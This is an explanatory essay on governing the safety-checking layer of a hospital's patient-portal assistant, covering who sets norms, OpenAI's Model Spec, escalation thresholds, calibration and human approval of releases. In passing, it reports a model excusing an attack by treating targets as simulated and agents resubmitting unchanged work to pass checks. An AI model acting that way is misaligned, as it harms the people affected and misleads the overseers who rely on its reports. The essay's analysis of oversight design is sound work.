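That further argument is about who is entitled to decide, and it would hold even if models predicted human judgements perfectly. Krentsel and colleagues also rely on it, since they define stakeholders as the people authorised to judge a system's behaviour and settle its trade-offs. A hospital answers to patients, regulators and courts for what its assistant sends. If a norm permits advice that injures someone, the hospital has to explain why it chose that norm and cannot pass the responsibility to the model that drafted it.

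OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a related case for the company's Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. The paper argues that intelligence alone does not determine which ethical trade-offs to make. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would set all the boundaries, and people would have no way to debate them.

A small dispute over the Spec shows why intelligence does not settle such questions. Suppose a user tells an assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse, then asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant follows the later request only if the user explicitly overrides the earlier instruction. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, accepts this as a valid option but thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Both sides understand the situation but disagree about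 how much control people should have over their later selves, and a more intelligent model would still have to make that choice.

The Spec version OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might decide as a decision the user has already made. The same distinction is useful for norms. If a model predicts a hospital ethics committee's rulings with 95 per cent accuracy, the hospital can use the predictions to prepare the agenda, but the committee still hasn't ruled on anything.

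The argument from authority doesn't settle which people should decide. The people accountable for a system and the people affected by it can want different norms. A hospital worried about lawsuits might send every medication question to a clinician, while patients might prefer a quick answer to a safe one that takes two days. OpenAI puts itself first. It sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the model within whatever remains, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains.

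### Models that draft and apply norms

One objection is that models already do much of this work well. OpenAI used models such as GPT-5 to help write test prompts, with short marking guides, for each part of the Spec, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. *EUDAIMONIA* found that on some norms, model judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other.

The objection shows that people don't have to write every norm themselves. A hospital could reasonably ask an agent to draft norms from regulations and past incidents, and then have a committee amend them. But a draft has no authority until someone adopts it, so the argument from authority still holds.

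Applying a norm also involves more interpretation than the objection suggests. OpenAI's marking guides made the grading model more accurate, even though the Spec already describes the desired behaviour and should in theory make them unnecessary. In separate work, OpenAI warned that rankings under the Spec depend on which model does the ranking, because the text leaves so much open. For example, the Spec's statement that models should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum has several plausible readings. Whoever chooses the model that applies a norm therefore has some say in what the norm means.

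### Published rules and their revisions

The Model Spec contains hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Revisions usually start from public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in safety policy or new products. OpenAI compares the process to the way case law interprets a constitution, since general principles cannot anticipate every case.

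OpenAI revised the Spec twice within 72 days in 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August revision clarified how models should deal with teenagers and false premises, and removed advice meant for older models. The October revision added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and reorganised the document around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

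One rule in the October version requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless it is explicitly told otherwise. A model that followed this rule could not excuse an attack by deciding that its targets were simulated, as Claude Mythos 5 often did when UK AISI replayed its July incident. But OpenAI also moved the broader principle of controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, which thezvi regrets. thezvi mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, although OpenAI says it aims to choose examples near an important boundary.

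Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. An agent can more easily check whether a model followed the instruction "obtain a clinician's review before changing a dose" than whether it followed "be a caring adviser", although a description of good character may offer some guidance where no rule applies.

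Neither kind of document guarantees the behaviour it describes. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the October version. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Either change can be right, but relaxing a norm is also the easiest way to reduce the number of breaches. A hospital that judges a team by the number of breaches should therefore not let that team decide what counts as a breach.

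### Searching for faults in the rules

Agents can search for faults in the norms much as they search for faults in the oracle. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this with generated dilemmas. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three models then wrote requests that force an assistant to trade one value off against the other, including versions in which the user clearly favours one side. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, including one in which an employee wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

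Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores, using whichever of the two values had the larger figure. The cut-off for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six answers score 1 and six score 4. In a set of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

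The next step was to test whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules. Three judge models checked answers from five OpenAI models against the full Model Spec, with 1,000 requests in each sample. An answer failed if a majority of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the five |
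|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative because if five models give different answers and every answer fails, the rules may have left no acceptable answer. In a closer comparison, all five failed on 9.7 per cent of the requests with high disagreement and 0.7 per cent of those with low disagreement. A reviewer reading 100 requests a day would find about ten such cases among high-disagreement requests and about one in a random sample.

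Zhang and colleagues also found cases where very different answers all passed, which suggests that the rules were too coarse to distinguish good answers from poor ones. Disagreement between the judges also pointed to problems with the rules, because they often interpreted the same wording differently. Each pair of judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Agreement among the three, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect.

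| What the agents observe | Likely fault | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers, all of which fail | Two norms conflict | One norm requires an immediate answer and another requires clinician review, but no clinician is on duty |
| Different answers, all of which pass | The norms are silent or too coarse | One reply sends the patient to hospital and another tells her to phone in the morning |
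| Judges disagree about one answer | The wording is ambiguous | Judges cannot agree whether "drink more water" is medical advice |

The percentages depend heavily on how the judges' votes are counted. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the 9.7 per cent becomes 49.4 per cent. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often real users run into faulty rules. The five models come from one company, so they could all fail because of a shared fault in training. Like a comparison between two judges, the method also misses any error that all the models share.

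A hospital could still use the approach on a smaller scale. Forty norms make 780 pairs, and ten dilemmas for each pair make 7,800 cases, which would take one reviewer 78 days to read. If 5 per cent produced high disagreement, the reviewer could read only those 390 in about four days.

### Revising a norm

Suppose a patient writes at night that her lips have swollen since she started an antibiotic, and asks whether to take the next dose. If the assistant proposes urgent escalation, the portal's program accepts it, because urgent escalation ranks above the clinician review required for medication advice. But none of the norms covers what the assistant may tell her while she waits.

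People first have to decide whether the system or the norm is at fault. In Krentsel and colleagues' scheme, developers repair the system if it violated an adequate requirement, and revise the requirement if the requirement permitted something that responsible people reject. The Flywheel's verification record makes this decision harder because it only records whether a case violates a norm, so it logs a harmful reply that violates none as a successful defence. Malomgré and Simoens do want people to deal with new kinds of norms and disputed verdicts, so a hospital could add a third verdict, "possibly harmful, no norm applies", and send those cases to the people who set the norms.

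Krentsel and colleagues suggest asking people to judge the problem case before showing them what the agent recommends. The hospital's committee might decide that the assistant should tell patients with signs of a severe allergic reaction to call emergency services and not to take another dose until they have spoken to a clinician. An agent can then draft the norm and replay it over past messages, as it would a patch, to show whether it is broader than the committee meant. The replay should include candidate flaws that the checker dismissed under the old norms.

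Norms also need an owner, a stated scope and a reason for review, or they accumulate. Earlier AI developers built expert systems by encoding specialists' judgement as explicit rules. As the rules multiplied, they contradicted one another, interacted unpredictably and became hard to maintain. Krentsel and colleagues warn that agents make this worse by proposing rules faster than people can reconcile them.

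### Public input

The people affected by an AI system's rules seldom write them. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed.

The comparison used GPT-5 to rank responses by applying the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training included human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the text. Some of the agreement may therefore come from GPT-5's interpretation rather than from the Spec itself. OpenAI also decided which disagreements would lead to changes, so participants could influence the rules but not decide them.

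A hospital could survey its patients in the same way, but an overall majority can hide the views of the patients a norm affects most. In a random sample of 1,000 patients, the margin of error for a yes-or-no question is about 3 percentage points. If 50 of them have kidney disease, the margin for that group is about 14 points. To revise a norm about drugs that are dangerous for damaged kidneys, the hospital would need to recruit more patients with kidney disease directly.

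## Setting the thresholds

A norm defines which replies are unacceptable, but nobody knows for certain whether a draft from the assistant breaches it. So the hospital also sets thresholds in the enforcement layer for how likely harm must be before the system holds a draft back.

### The basic policy and a looser one

The basic rule is to withhold any reply with high prediction uncertainty or low audit coverage, no matter how good its safety score is. For high-risk actions, such as irreversible operations, Malomgré and Simoens also let the enforcement layer require explicit confirmation or limit the assistant to approved tools. A single timeout affects only that action, but repeated timeouts trip a circuit breaker. This moves the whole deployment into a reduced mode so that a slow oracle doesn't cause further failures.

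Withholding a reply can also do harm. A patient who reports chest pain and hears nothing may wait when she should call an ambulance, so the hospital needs a standard message to send in place of a withheld reply.

The medical demonstrations use a looser policy, which applies four checks in order:

1. If prediction uncertainty is at or above its threshold, escalate.
2. If the safety score is below 0.4, block.
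3. If audit coverage uncertainty is at or above 0.6, the evidence is insufficient or conflicting, and the score is below 0.85, escalate.
4. Otherwise, allow.

The two policies differ most for classes of replies that nobody has audited. The table assumes low prediction uncertainty.

| Reply in an unaudited class | Basic rule | Medical demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, score 0.7 | Withhold | Allow |
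| Conflicting evidence, score 0.9 | Withhold | Allow |
| Conflicting evidence, score 0.7 | Withhold | Escalate |
| Any evidence, score 0.3 | Withhold | Block |

Malomgré and Simoens loosened the rule so that routine, well-supported replies would not escalate merely because their class was new. This saves a lot of work, but it lets a high score make up for a lack of checking. The coverage measure is meant to protect against the oracle being confidently wrong, yet in the second row the oracle's own score turns that protection off. The third check also leaves out replies whose evidence status is unknown.

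### Deriving a threshold from costs

Write *p* for the chance that a reply is harmful, *R* for the cost of a review and *H* for the cost of a harm that reaches a patient. Sending the reply without review costs *p* × *H* on average, and reviewing it costs *R*. Review is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > *R* ÷ *H*

The threshold depends on the burden of a review (*R*) and the damage from a missed harm (*H*). If *H* is 50 times *R*, the hospital should escalate any reply with more than a 2 per cent chance of harm. If *H* is 10 times *R*, the cut-off is 10 per cent. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves an equivalent rule for AI agents that can either act or ask a person. An agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − *R* ÷ *H*, which is 98 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second.

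The formula assumes that a review always prevents the harm. If reviewers catch only 80 per cent of harmful replies, each review prevents less harm on average, so the first cut-off rises to 2.5 per cent. A full queue also raises the cut-off, because each extra case delays others.

The same trade-off can guide the coverage threshold. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule for clean samples, clinicians would need to read about 150 replies and find none harmful to show that a class is below the 2 per cent cut-off, or about 30 for the 10 per cent cut-off. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the release of whole models. The worse an unsafe release would be compared with a delay, the more clean tests a developer needs, and a harm ten times rarer requires about ten times as many.

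Without reviewers, the threshold depends on the relative weight of two possible errors. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a model decides whether to keep a donated kidney in the usual allocation sequence. If wrongly keeping it there carries a loss of 1 and wrongly moving it a loss of *β*, the model should keep it when the probability that it belongs there is at least 1 ÷ (1 + *β*). The paper specifies seven values of *β*, from 0.1 to 9, which lower the threshold from 91 to 10 per cent. A hospital committee could ask for a similar range before choosing its own figure.

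Pauker and Kassirer derived a rule of this kind for doctors' treatment decisions in 1975, but according to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), people seldom use it to set thresholds in practice. Machine-learning researchers typically use 0.5, which the paper calls a convention. In the kidney formula, 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally harmful.

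### Sending, asking and blocking

A system that can ask a person needs two thresholds. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), explained why, using LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open the calendar, ask the user, or wait. Each option had one value if the user wanted help and another if the user did not. The expected utility of acting was:

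*p* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value if unwanted)

LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than doing the right thing at once. LookOut therefore waited at low probabilities, asked in the middle range and acted at high ones.

The hospital can send a reply, ask a clinician about it, or block it. Suppose blocking a good reply carries a penalty of 5, because the patient has to write again or phone.

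| Option | Cost if harmful | Cost if fine | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 50 | 0 | 50 × *p* |
| Ask a clinician | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block | 0 | 5 | 5 × (1 − *p*) |

Sending a reply has the lowest expected loss below 2 per cent, escalating it to a person between 2 and 80 per cent, and blocking it above 80 per cent. With these losses, the system needs much stronger evidence to block a reply than to escalate it.

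The best thresholds also change with circumstances. Horvitz noted that an unwanted interruption does more harm when a user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require more confidence before it acts. When a patient has urgent symptoms, a wrong reply and a wait for review both do more harm, so the best threshold could be higher or lower. The patient-portal demonstration lowers its threshold for prediction uncertainty as urgency rises, from 0.50 for routine messages to 0.30 for semi-urgent ones and 0.20 for urgent ones.

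LookOut's users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that a threshold set directly still implies values. If the portal's uncertainty figures were probabilities of harm, a threshold of 0.50 would mean that missing a harmful reply is only as bad as doing two reviews. At about five minutes a review, the hospital would be treating a harmful routine reply as equivalent to ten minutes of a clinician's time. Malomgré and Simoens don't claim that the figures are probabilities, and they don't derive the thresholds from values like these. A hospital that copied their thresholds would still be accepting a trade-off of this kind without having discussed it.

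### Whose harm counts

An agent can estimate *p* from past replies and their outcomes, but those records don't contain *H*. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions based on this difference. In one, a student has passed none of nine courses, and the model is asked whether to intervene. The question gives the cost of missing a dropout, but for an unnecessary intervention it gives only the time required, 45 minutes. The correct answer is to report a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision.

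Setting *H* at 50 or at 10 is a judgement about how much weight to give a patient's suffering relative to a clinician's time and other patients' waiting. People can agree that a reply has a 5 per cent chance of harm and still disagree about whether to send it. An average can also understate the harm to the most vulnerable patients. If *H* is 500 for a wrong dose given to a patient with kidney disease, the cut-off for her replies should be 0.2 per cent.

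Philosophers discuss this problem as one of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The same reasoning applies to sending a reply, which means acting on the hypothesis that it is safe. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas comparing emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

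Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to accept it to the people who act on it. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating a pet monkey but not a child. A scientist's decision to accept or reject the batch can't suit both the doctor and the vet, but each can use the probability to decide whether to give the vaccine.

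The Flywheel largely follows Jeffrey's division. The oracle outputs its signals, and the enforcement layer applies the hospital's policy, so a vendor could sell the same oracle to a hospital and a veterinary clinic. But Malomgré and Simoens have the vendor define the threshold for acceptable prediction uncertainty. The vendor then partly decides which replies a person sees. A hospital that wants to keep this decision has to set the threshold itself.

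Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Douglas's more practical answer, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is that value judgements affect the probability before anyone reports it. Her main example is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists classified the same liver slides three times and got different tumour counts. The third time, seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. Treating borderline slides as healthy makes dioxin look safer and could lead to weak regulation, while treating them as cancerous could lead to unnecessary costs for industry. Hiding the doses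 from the pathologists would not have solved this, because obvious liver damage would have revealed which slides came from the higher doses.

The people who label an oracle's training data face the same choice. Suppose 10,000 past replies include 200 that are clearly harmful and 300 that are borderline. If the labellers call the borderline replies safe, the oracle learns a harm rate of 2 per cent, and if they call them harmful, it learns a rate of 5 per cent. Philosophers still argue about whether Jeffrey's position holds in such cases. His division is still useful to a hospital because it makes the largest value judgement explicit, but the hospital should also ask its vendor how the labellers treated borderline cases.

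### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule needs a probability of harm. The portal's penalty-based safety score isn't one, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 10 per cent chance of harm. A model is well *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often harm occurs. For example, if it assigns a 2 per cent chance of harm to each of 100 replies, about 2 of them should turn out to be harmful.

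In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) measured the calibration of models that return a score instead of text. They sorted scores into ten ranges, compared the average score in each with the actual rate, and averaged the gaps. The table gives some of these average gaps in percentage points, where 0 is perfect. Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna return probabilities by design, and Qwen3Guard specialises in safety. Kev is a small open model that Messoudi and Mansar also trained on about 10,000 examples from their datasets.

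| Model | Moderation (WildGuardMix) | Moderation (Aegis) | Prompt injection | Agent safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 3.4 | 18.3 | 18.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 10.3 | 29.7 | 26.2 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8.5 | 27.7 | 47.4 | not tested |
| Kev before training | 12.1 | 25.7 | 22.5 | 25.5 |
| Kev after training | 11.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 5.9 |

Jev's error was more than five times as large on one moderation dataset as on the other, so a vendor's calibration figure may not hold for a hospital's messages. A model can also rank cases well while its probabilities are badly wrong. On prompt injection (instructions hidden in data), Qwen3Guard scored a random attack above a random harmless input about 97 per cent of the time, but its scores were off by 47 points on average. Good ranking is enough for choosing which hundred cases to read first, but a cut-off of 2 per cent needs accurate probabilities.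 Even Jev's best average error is larger than that cut-off. The error may be smaller at the low end of the scale, and the hospital would have to measure it there.

Small errors in estimated risk matter most when the cut-off is strict. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimates shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If the oracle understates every risk by 3 points, a 2 per cent cut-off lets through replies with up to a 5 per cent chance of harm.

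Language models that decide when to ask a person also apply different thresholds, and they often misjudge their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models, including some from the GPT-5 family, tasks such as predicting loan approvals, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once the stated accuracy passed about 53 per cent, while GPT-5-nano needed about 91 per cent. Without the accuracy figure, models overestimated their accuracy in 66 per cent of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80 per cent, close to the true 78, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

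Stating the costs in the prompt helped, mainly when models also reasoned for longer. GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65 to 87 per cent. A small model trained to write out the cost calculation made almost no mistakes. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84 per cent, so it still needed a reliable probability from another source.

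A separate model can sometimes supply that probability. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports many answers that a language model rated 100 per cent certain and the estimator rated less than 1 per cent likely to be right. All were wrong. But people still had to review 79 per cent of answers to bring the whole system to 95 per cent accuracy, even with the estimator choosing which ones they checked.

Operators can also correct the scores they have with *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, using cases whose outcomes people know. In *NEXUS* (2026), it reduced the calibration error of a risk scorer for agents about 6.5-fold. A small test reveals little about where to put a threshold. On about 64 test cases in the same study, thresholds of 0.30 and 0.10 scored the same as 0.75 and 0.70 on a combined measure of misses and false alarms.

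Messoudi and Mansar test thresholds directly, trying them in a fixed order on labelled cases and stopping when they can no longer show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the harm rate among allowed cases is within a set limit. On new data, the harm rate exceeded the limit in 7.8 per cent of settings, compared with roughly half for simpler methods, such as treating scores as probabilities. Their strictest limit was 5 per cent. To certify a limit of 2 per cent, a hospital would need at least 114 labelled replies below the threshold, none of them harmful. The limit applies to the average across all replies sent, so some individual replies can still exceed the cost rule's cut-off.

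### Updates and gradual loosening

A threshold that works today can fail after an update to the oracle. When Messoudi and Mansar trained Kev, it became much better at ranking documents by relevance to programming questions, but its calibration error on that task rose from 5.1 to 16.0 points. An operator who checked only the ranking would have missed the larger error and kept the old threshold.

An update to the assistant can do the same even if the oracle doesn't change. Suppose 1 per cent of replies with a certain score used to be harmful. If the new assistant makes more convincing mistakes, that share might rise to 4 per cent. The hospital should therefore check calibration on newly judged replies after either update, and escalate more cases until it has done so.

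People can also loosen a threshold little by little to reduce their workload. Take 10,000 replies a day and a perfectly calibrated oracle. It gives 9,000 of them a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, 500 a 3 per cent chance, 300 a 6 per cent chance and 200 a 20 per cent chance. If reviewers catch every harmful reply they see, the results are:

| Cut-off | Escalated | Harmful replies sent | Total cost if a harm costs 50 | Total cost if a harm costs 10 |
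|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 9 | 1,450 | 1,090 |
| 5% | 500 | 24 | 1,700 | 740 |
| 10% | 200 | 42 | 2,300 | 620 |

If each reviewer handles 100 cases a day, the first cut-off needs ten reviewers and the last needs two. The last is also the best choice if each harmful reply costs 10. If each costs 50, every step from the first cut-off towards the last makes the overall result worse, but the manager sees the savings immediately and may never hear about the extra harmful replies.

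In the Flywheel's low-risk mode, an agent could loosen a threshold without a person's approval. A hospital could require a person's approval for any loosening and record how many reviews a harm is worth under the new threshold. A committee that had agreed to value a harm at 50 reviews might let the threshold rise gradually from 2 to 5 per cent, but it would probably hesitate to sign a statement that a harm is now worth only 20 reviews.

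### Measuring whether the system is safer

In the portal demonstration, Malomgré and Simoens count the system as successful if escalations disappear and it still allows and blocks the right cases. They can check those decisions on their own test cases. With live messages, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and the escalation rate can fall for many reasons.

| Why escalations fall | Effect on harm reaching patients |
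|---|---|
| The assistant writes better drafts | Falls |
| Patients ask easier questions | Falls, although the system is no better |
| Someone raises the cut-off | Rises |
| An agent marks a class as audited before anyone reads its replies | Rises if the class contains bad replies |
| An update makes the oracle overconfident | Rises |

Recalibrating risk scores can lower the number of items flagged at a fixed threshold, even when the items themselves have not changed. In *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), recalibration reduced the number of flagged query groups from 119 to 105 out of 400.

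The hospital needs to know how many harmful replies go out and how many good ones it holds back. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a rate for each. *Missed detection risk* is the chance that a monitor fails to flag an unsafe case, and *false alarm risk* is the chance that it flags a safe one. In the example above, 82 of the 10,000 replies are harmful. Raising the cut-off from 2 to 10 per cent increases the share of harmful replies missed from 11 to 51 per cent and reduces false alarms from about 9 to 2 per cent of good replies.

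To estimate these rates, clinicians have to judge a sample of sent replies without seeing the oracle's scores. At the 10 per cent cut-off, a purely random sample of 300 replies would contain only about one harmful reply. The 800 sent replies with an estimated risk between 2 and 10 per cent contain 33 of the 42 harmful ones, so a sample of 200 from that group would contain about eight. Clinicians should still read some of the 9,000 low-risk replies, because an overconfident oracle's worst mistakes would be among them. The hospital can then multiply the harm rate in each group by the group's size and add the results to estimate the total number of harmful replies sent.

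To compare two versions of the system, the hospital can replay past messages through both, as it would for a patch, and have clinicians judge the replies that only one version would have sent.

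## Approving releases

After the refinement agent drafts and tests its patches, it packages them as a governance batch, and the hospital must decide whether to release the batch. The low-risk mode requires no human approval at this point, so the hospital needs to know what the release procedure checks automatically and what it leaves to an approver.

### From draft to full deployment

A batch contains patches, test evidence, a signature, links to breaches and two version numbers. The *parent version* is the version of the oracle that the agent patched, and the *target version* is the one the batch will create. The agent also enters the batch in a release ledger, which records releases and withdrawals.

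Malomgré and Simoens let a batch go live if and only if it meets three conditions:

- its signature is valid;
- the required regression evidence is present;
- its parent version fits the upgrade path allowed for the systems that will receive it.

The version condition prevents untested combinations of patches from going live. Suppose two agents both patch version 4, one to fix medication replies and the other to fix lab results. The medication batch goes live first and creates version 5. The lab batch still has version 4 as its parent, so the software rejects it, and its agent has to rebuild and retest it on version 5.

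The condition on evidence is looser, because it requires test results to be present but not to be good. Malomgré and Simoens do require a batch to pass its checks in their description of the refinement role. A hospital should put that requirement in the deployment rule itself.

A release manager then chooses a deployable batch and opens a release record with the rollout plan, its status and the measurements so far. The batch goes first to a small trial group, called a *canary*, then to a larger group, and finally to everyone. If the measurements get worse, the release manager records a rollback and instructs every copy of the system to return to the previous allowed version.

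Malomgré and Simoens don't specify how large the trial group should be or how long the trial should last. Suppose the assistant drafts 10,000 replies a day, the trial covers 5 per cent of them, and a faulty patch lets through one extra harmful reply per 1,000. A one-day trial of 500 replies has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one of these harmful replies. After six days and 3,000 replies, the chance is 95 per cent. By then about three harmful replies will have gone out, compared with 60 if the hospital had released the batch to everyone. These estimates depend on somebody recognising the harmful replies and on the trial group resembling the other patients. A trial in a sports-injury clinic, for example, would reveal little about a patch for replies about warfarin.

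A rollback withdraws the whole batch, so rolling back a batch of 20 because of one bad patch also reopens the failure families that the other 19 fixed. If each patch has a 2 per cent chance of a serious fault, a batch of that size has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty patch. Smaller batches reduce this problem but give the approver more decisions to make. The hospital also has to keep a list of earlier versions that are still acceptable, because the design's checks stop anyone from reinstalling an old version with known failures.

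### What the signature proves

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular secret key signed the batch and that nobody has altered it since. If a program holds the key, the signature doesn't show that a person has read the batch.

The label "regression-verified" in Malomgré and Simoens's sample batch records a test result but does not identify anyone who decided to accept the risk. The sample also has no links to breaches, and its rollout section is empty. An auditor could not tell from the batch alone why it exists, who authorised it or how the operator meant to release it. These gaps did no harm in the grid demonstration that the sample comes from, because no person took part in it.

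A hospital that wants human approval could require two signatures, one from the testing program and one made with a key that only a named safety officer can use. The software would reject any batch missing either signature.

The safety officer should also sign after the tests. In the Flywheel's description of the refinement role, a reviewer approves, rejects or modifies the proposed batch before the agent runs the regression tests, so the reviewer decides without the results. A batch modified after testing would need to be tested again.

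### Why the drafter should not approve

If the refinement agent approved its own release, approval would be fast, but a mistake it made in both the patch and the tests would go live without anyone else checking it. An agent may also try to get a weak result accepted, as some of Chen and colleagues' agents did by resubmitting an unchanged model.

A second agent can catch some of these mistakes, although it may miss the same ones as the first. It can't be held accountable for the result, so the hospital needs a person who can. That person also needs to be able to evaluate the decision. A legal commentary published by Mondaq argues that people who click "approve" without the time, context or expertise to do so don't provide accountability.

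Some effects of a release are also permanent. The hospital can withdraw a patch within minutes, but it can't recall a message that a patient has already acted on, and a warning that the oracle blocked on Friday may be useless by Monday. Monitoring after release can only limit the number of such cases.

The main drawback of separate approval is delay. If the oracle is letting overdoses through, waiting a day for a signature could do more harm than a clumsy patch. The Flywheel lets the blue team apply a temporary measure in an emergency if it logs the measure and later puts the correction through the normal release process. The hospital could restrict these measures to sending more replies to clinicians, so that a person still decides about each message.

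### What an approver needs to see

The table compares the contents of the sample batch with what a safety officer would need in order to judge the "stop taking" patch.

| The approver needs | The sample batch contains | For the "stop taking" patch |
|---|---|---|
| Representative cases | No cases and no links to breaches | The warfarin draft, a rewording that the patch misses and a correct reply that it blocks |
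| Other replies the patch affects | A predicted number of repaired flaws | The 120 approved replies from last month that the patch would block |
| Gaps in the tests | Nothing | A note that no test reply tells a patient to keep taking a drug |
| The way back | The previous version number | The version to restore, the person who can restore it at night, and a way to list the patients whose replies the patch has blocked |

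A list of gaps in the tests is the hardest item to supply, because an agent can't list situations it hasn't thought of. The hospital could ask a clinician, or an agent built on a different model, to compare the test cases with a month of real messages. If a tenth of the messages concern children and none of the tests do, the approver can ask for tests about children before signing.

Restoring the old version doesn't send the replies that the patch blocked, so staff have to use the list of affected patients to find and contact them.

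### Approving cases, batches or future changes

People can approve changes one at a time, approve a package of changes, or approve a type of change before any agent has drafted one.

| Approval | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Whether each high-impact case or patch is acceptable | It takes the most time, and the person may not see how patches interact |
| Batch | Whether a package of patches can go live | A bad patch can go unnoticed among good ones |
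| Advance | Which types of change agents may release, within what limits and after which tests | Nobody reads an individual patch before it takes effect |

Suppose the agents produce 40 patches a week. Item approval takes 20 hours a week if each patch takes half an hour to review. Batch approval takes four hours a week if the agents group the patches into four batches and each batch takes an hour to review. With advance approval, a committee might spend 20 hours once a year setting the limits, and a clinician might spend two hours a week reading a tenth of the patches after release.

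Item approval matches the Flywheel's high-risk mode, and batch approval matches its medium-risk mode. The low-risk mode counts as advance approval only if people have set the limits beforehand.

Those limits have to be measurable. The hospital might let an agent release a patch that only sends replies to a clinician, changes the outcome for no more than 0.5 per cent of last month's approved replies, passes the regression tests and completes a six-day trial. Even then, 40 patches a week could together change the outcome for up to 20 per cent of replies. The hospital therefore needs a second limit, on the total change since a person last reviewed the system, and it must not let the agents edit either limit.

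### Changes that regulators approve in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its first marketing application for a device that uses AI. It can then make the changes the FDA has authorised without submitting a new application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The FDA issued guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a newer version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

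According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the three parts of a plan describe the planned modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. If the hospital's oracle were part of a regulated device, the manufacturer might propose a plan for adding phrases that send medication replies to a clinician. Nobody knows the phrases in advance, so the plan would have to define the type of change, its limits and the tests. A patch for an unforeseen kind of failure would fall outside the plan.

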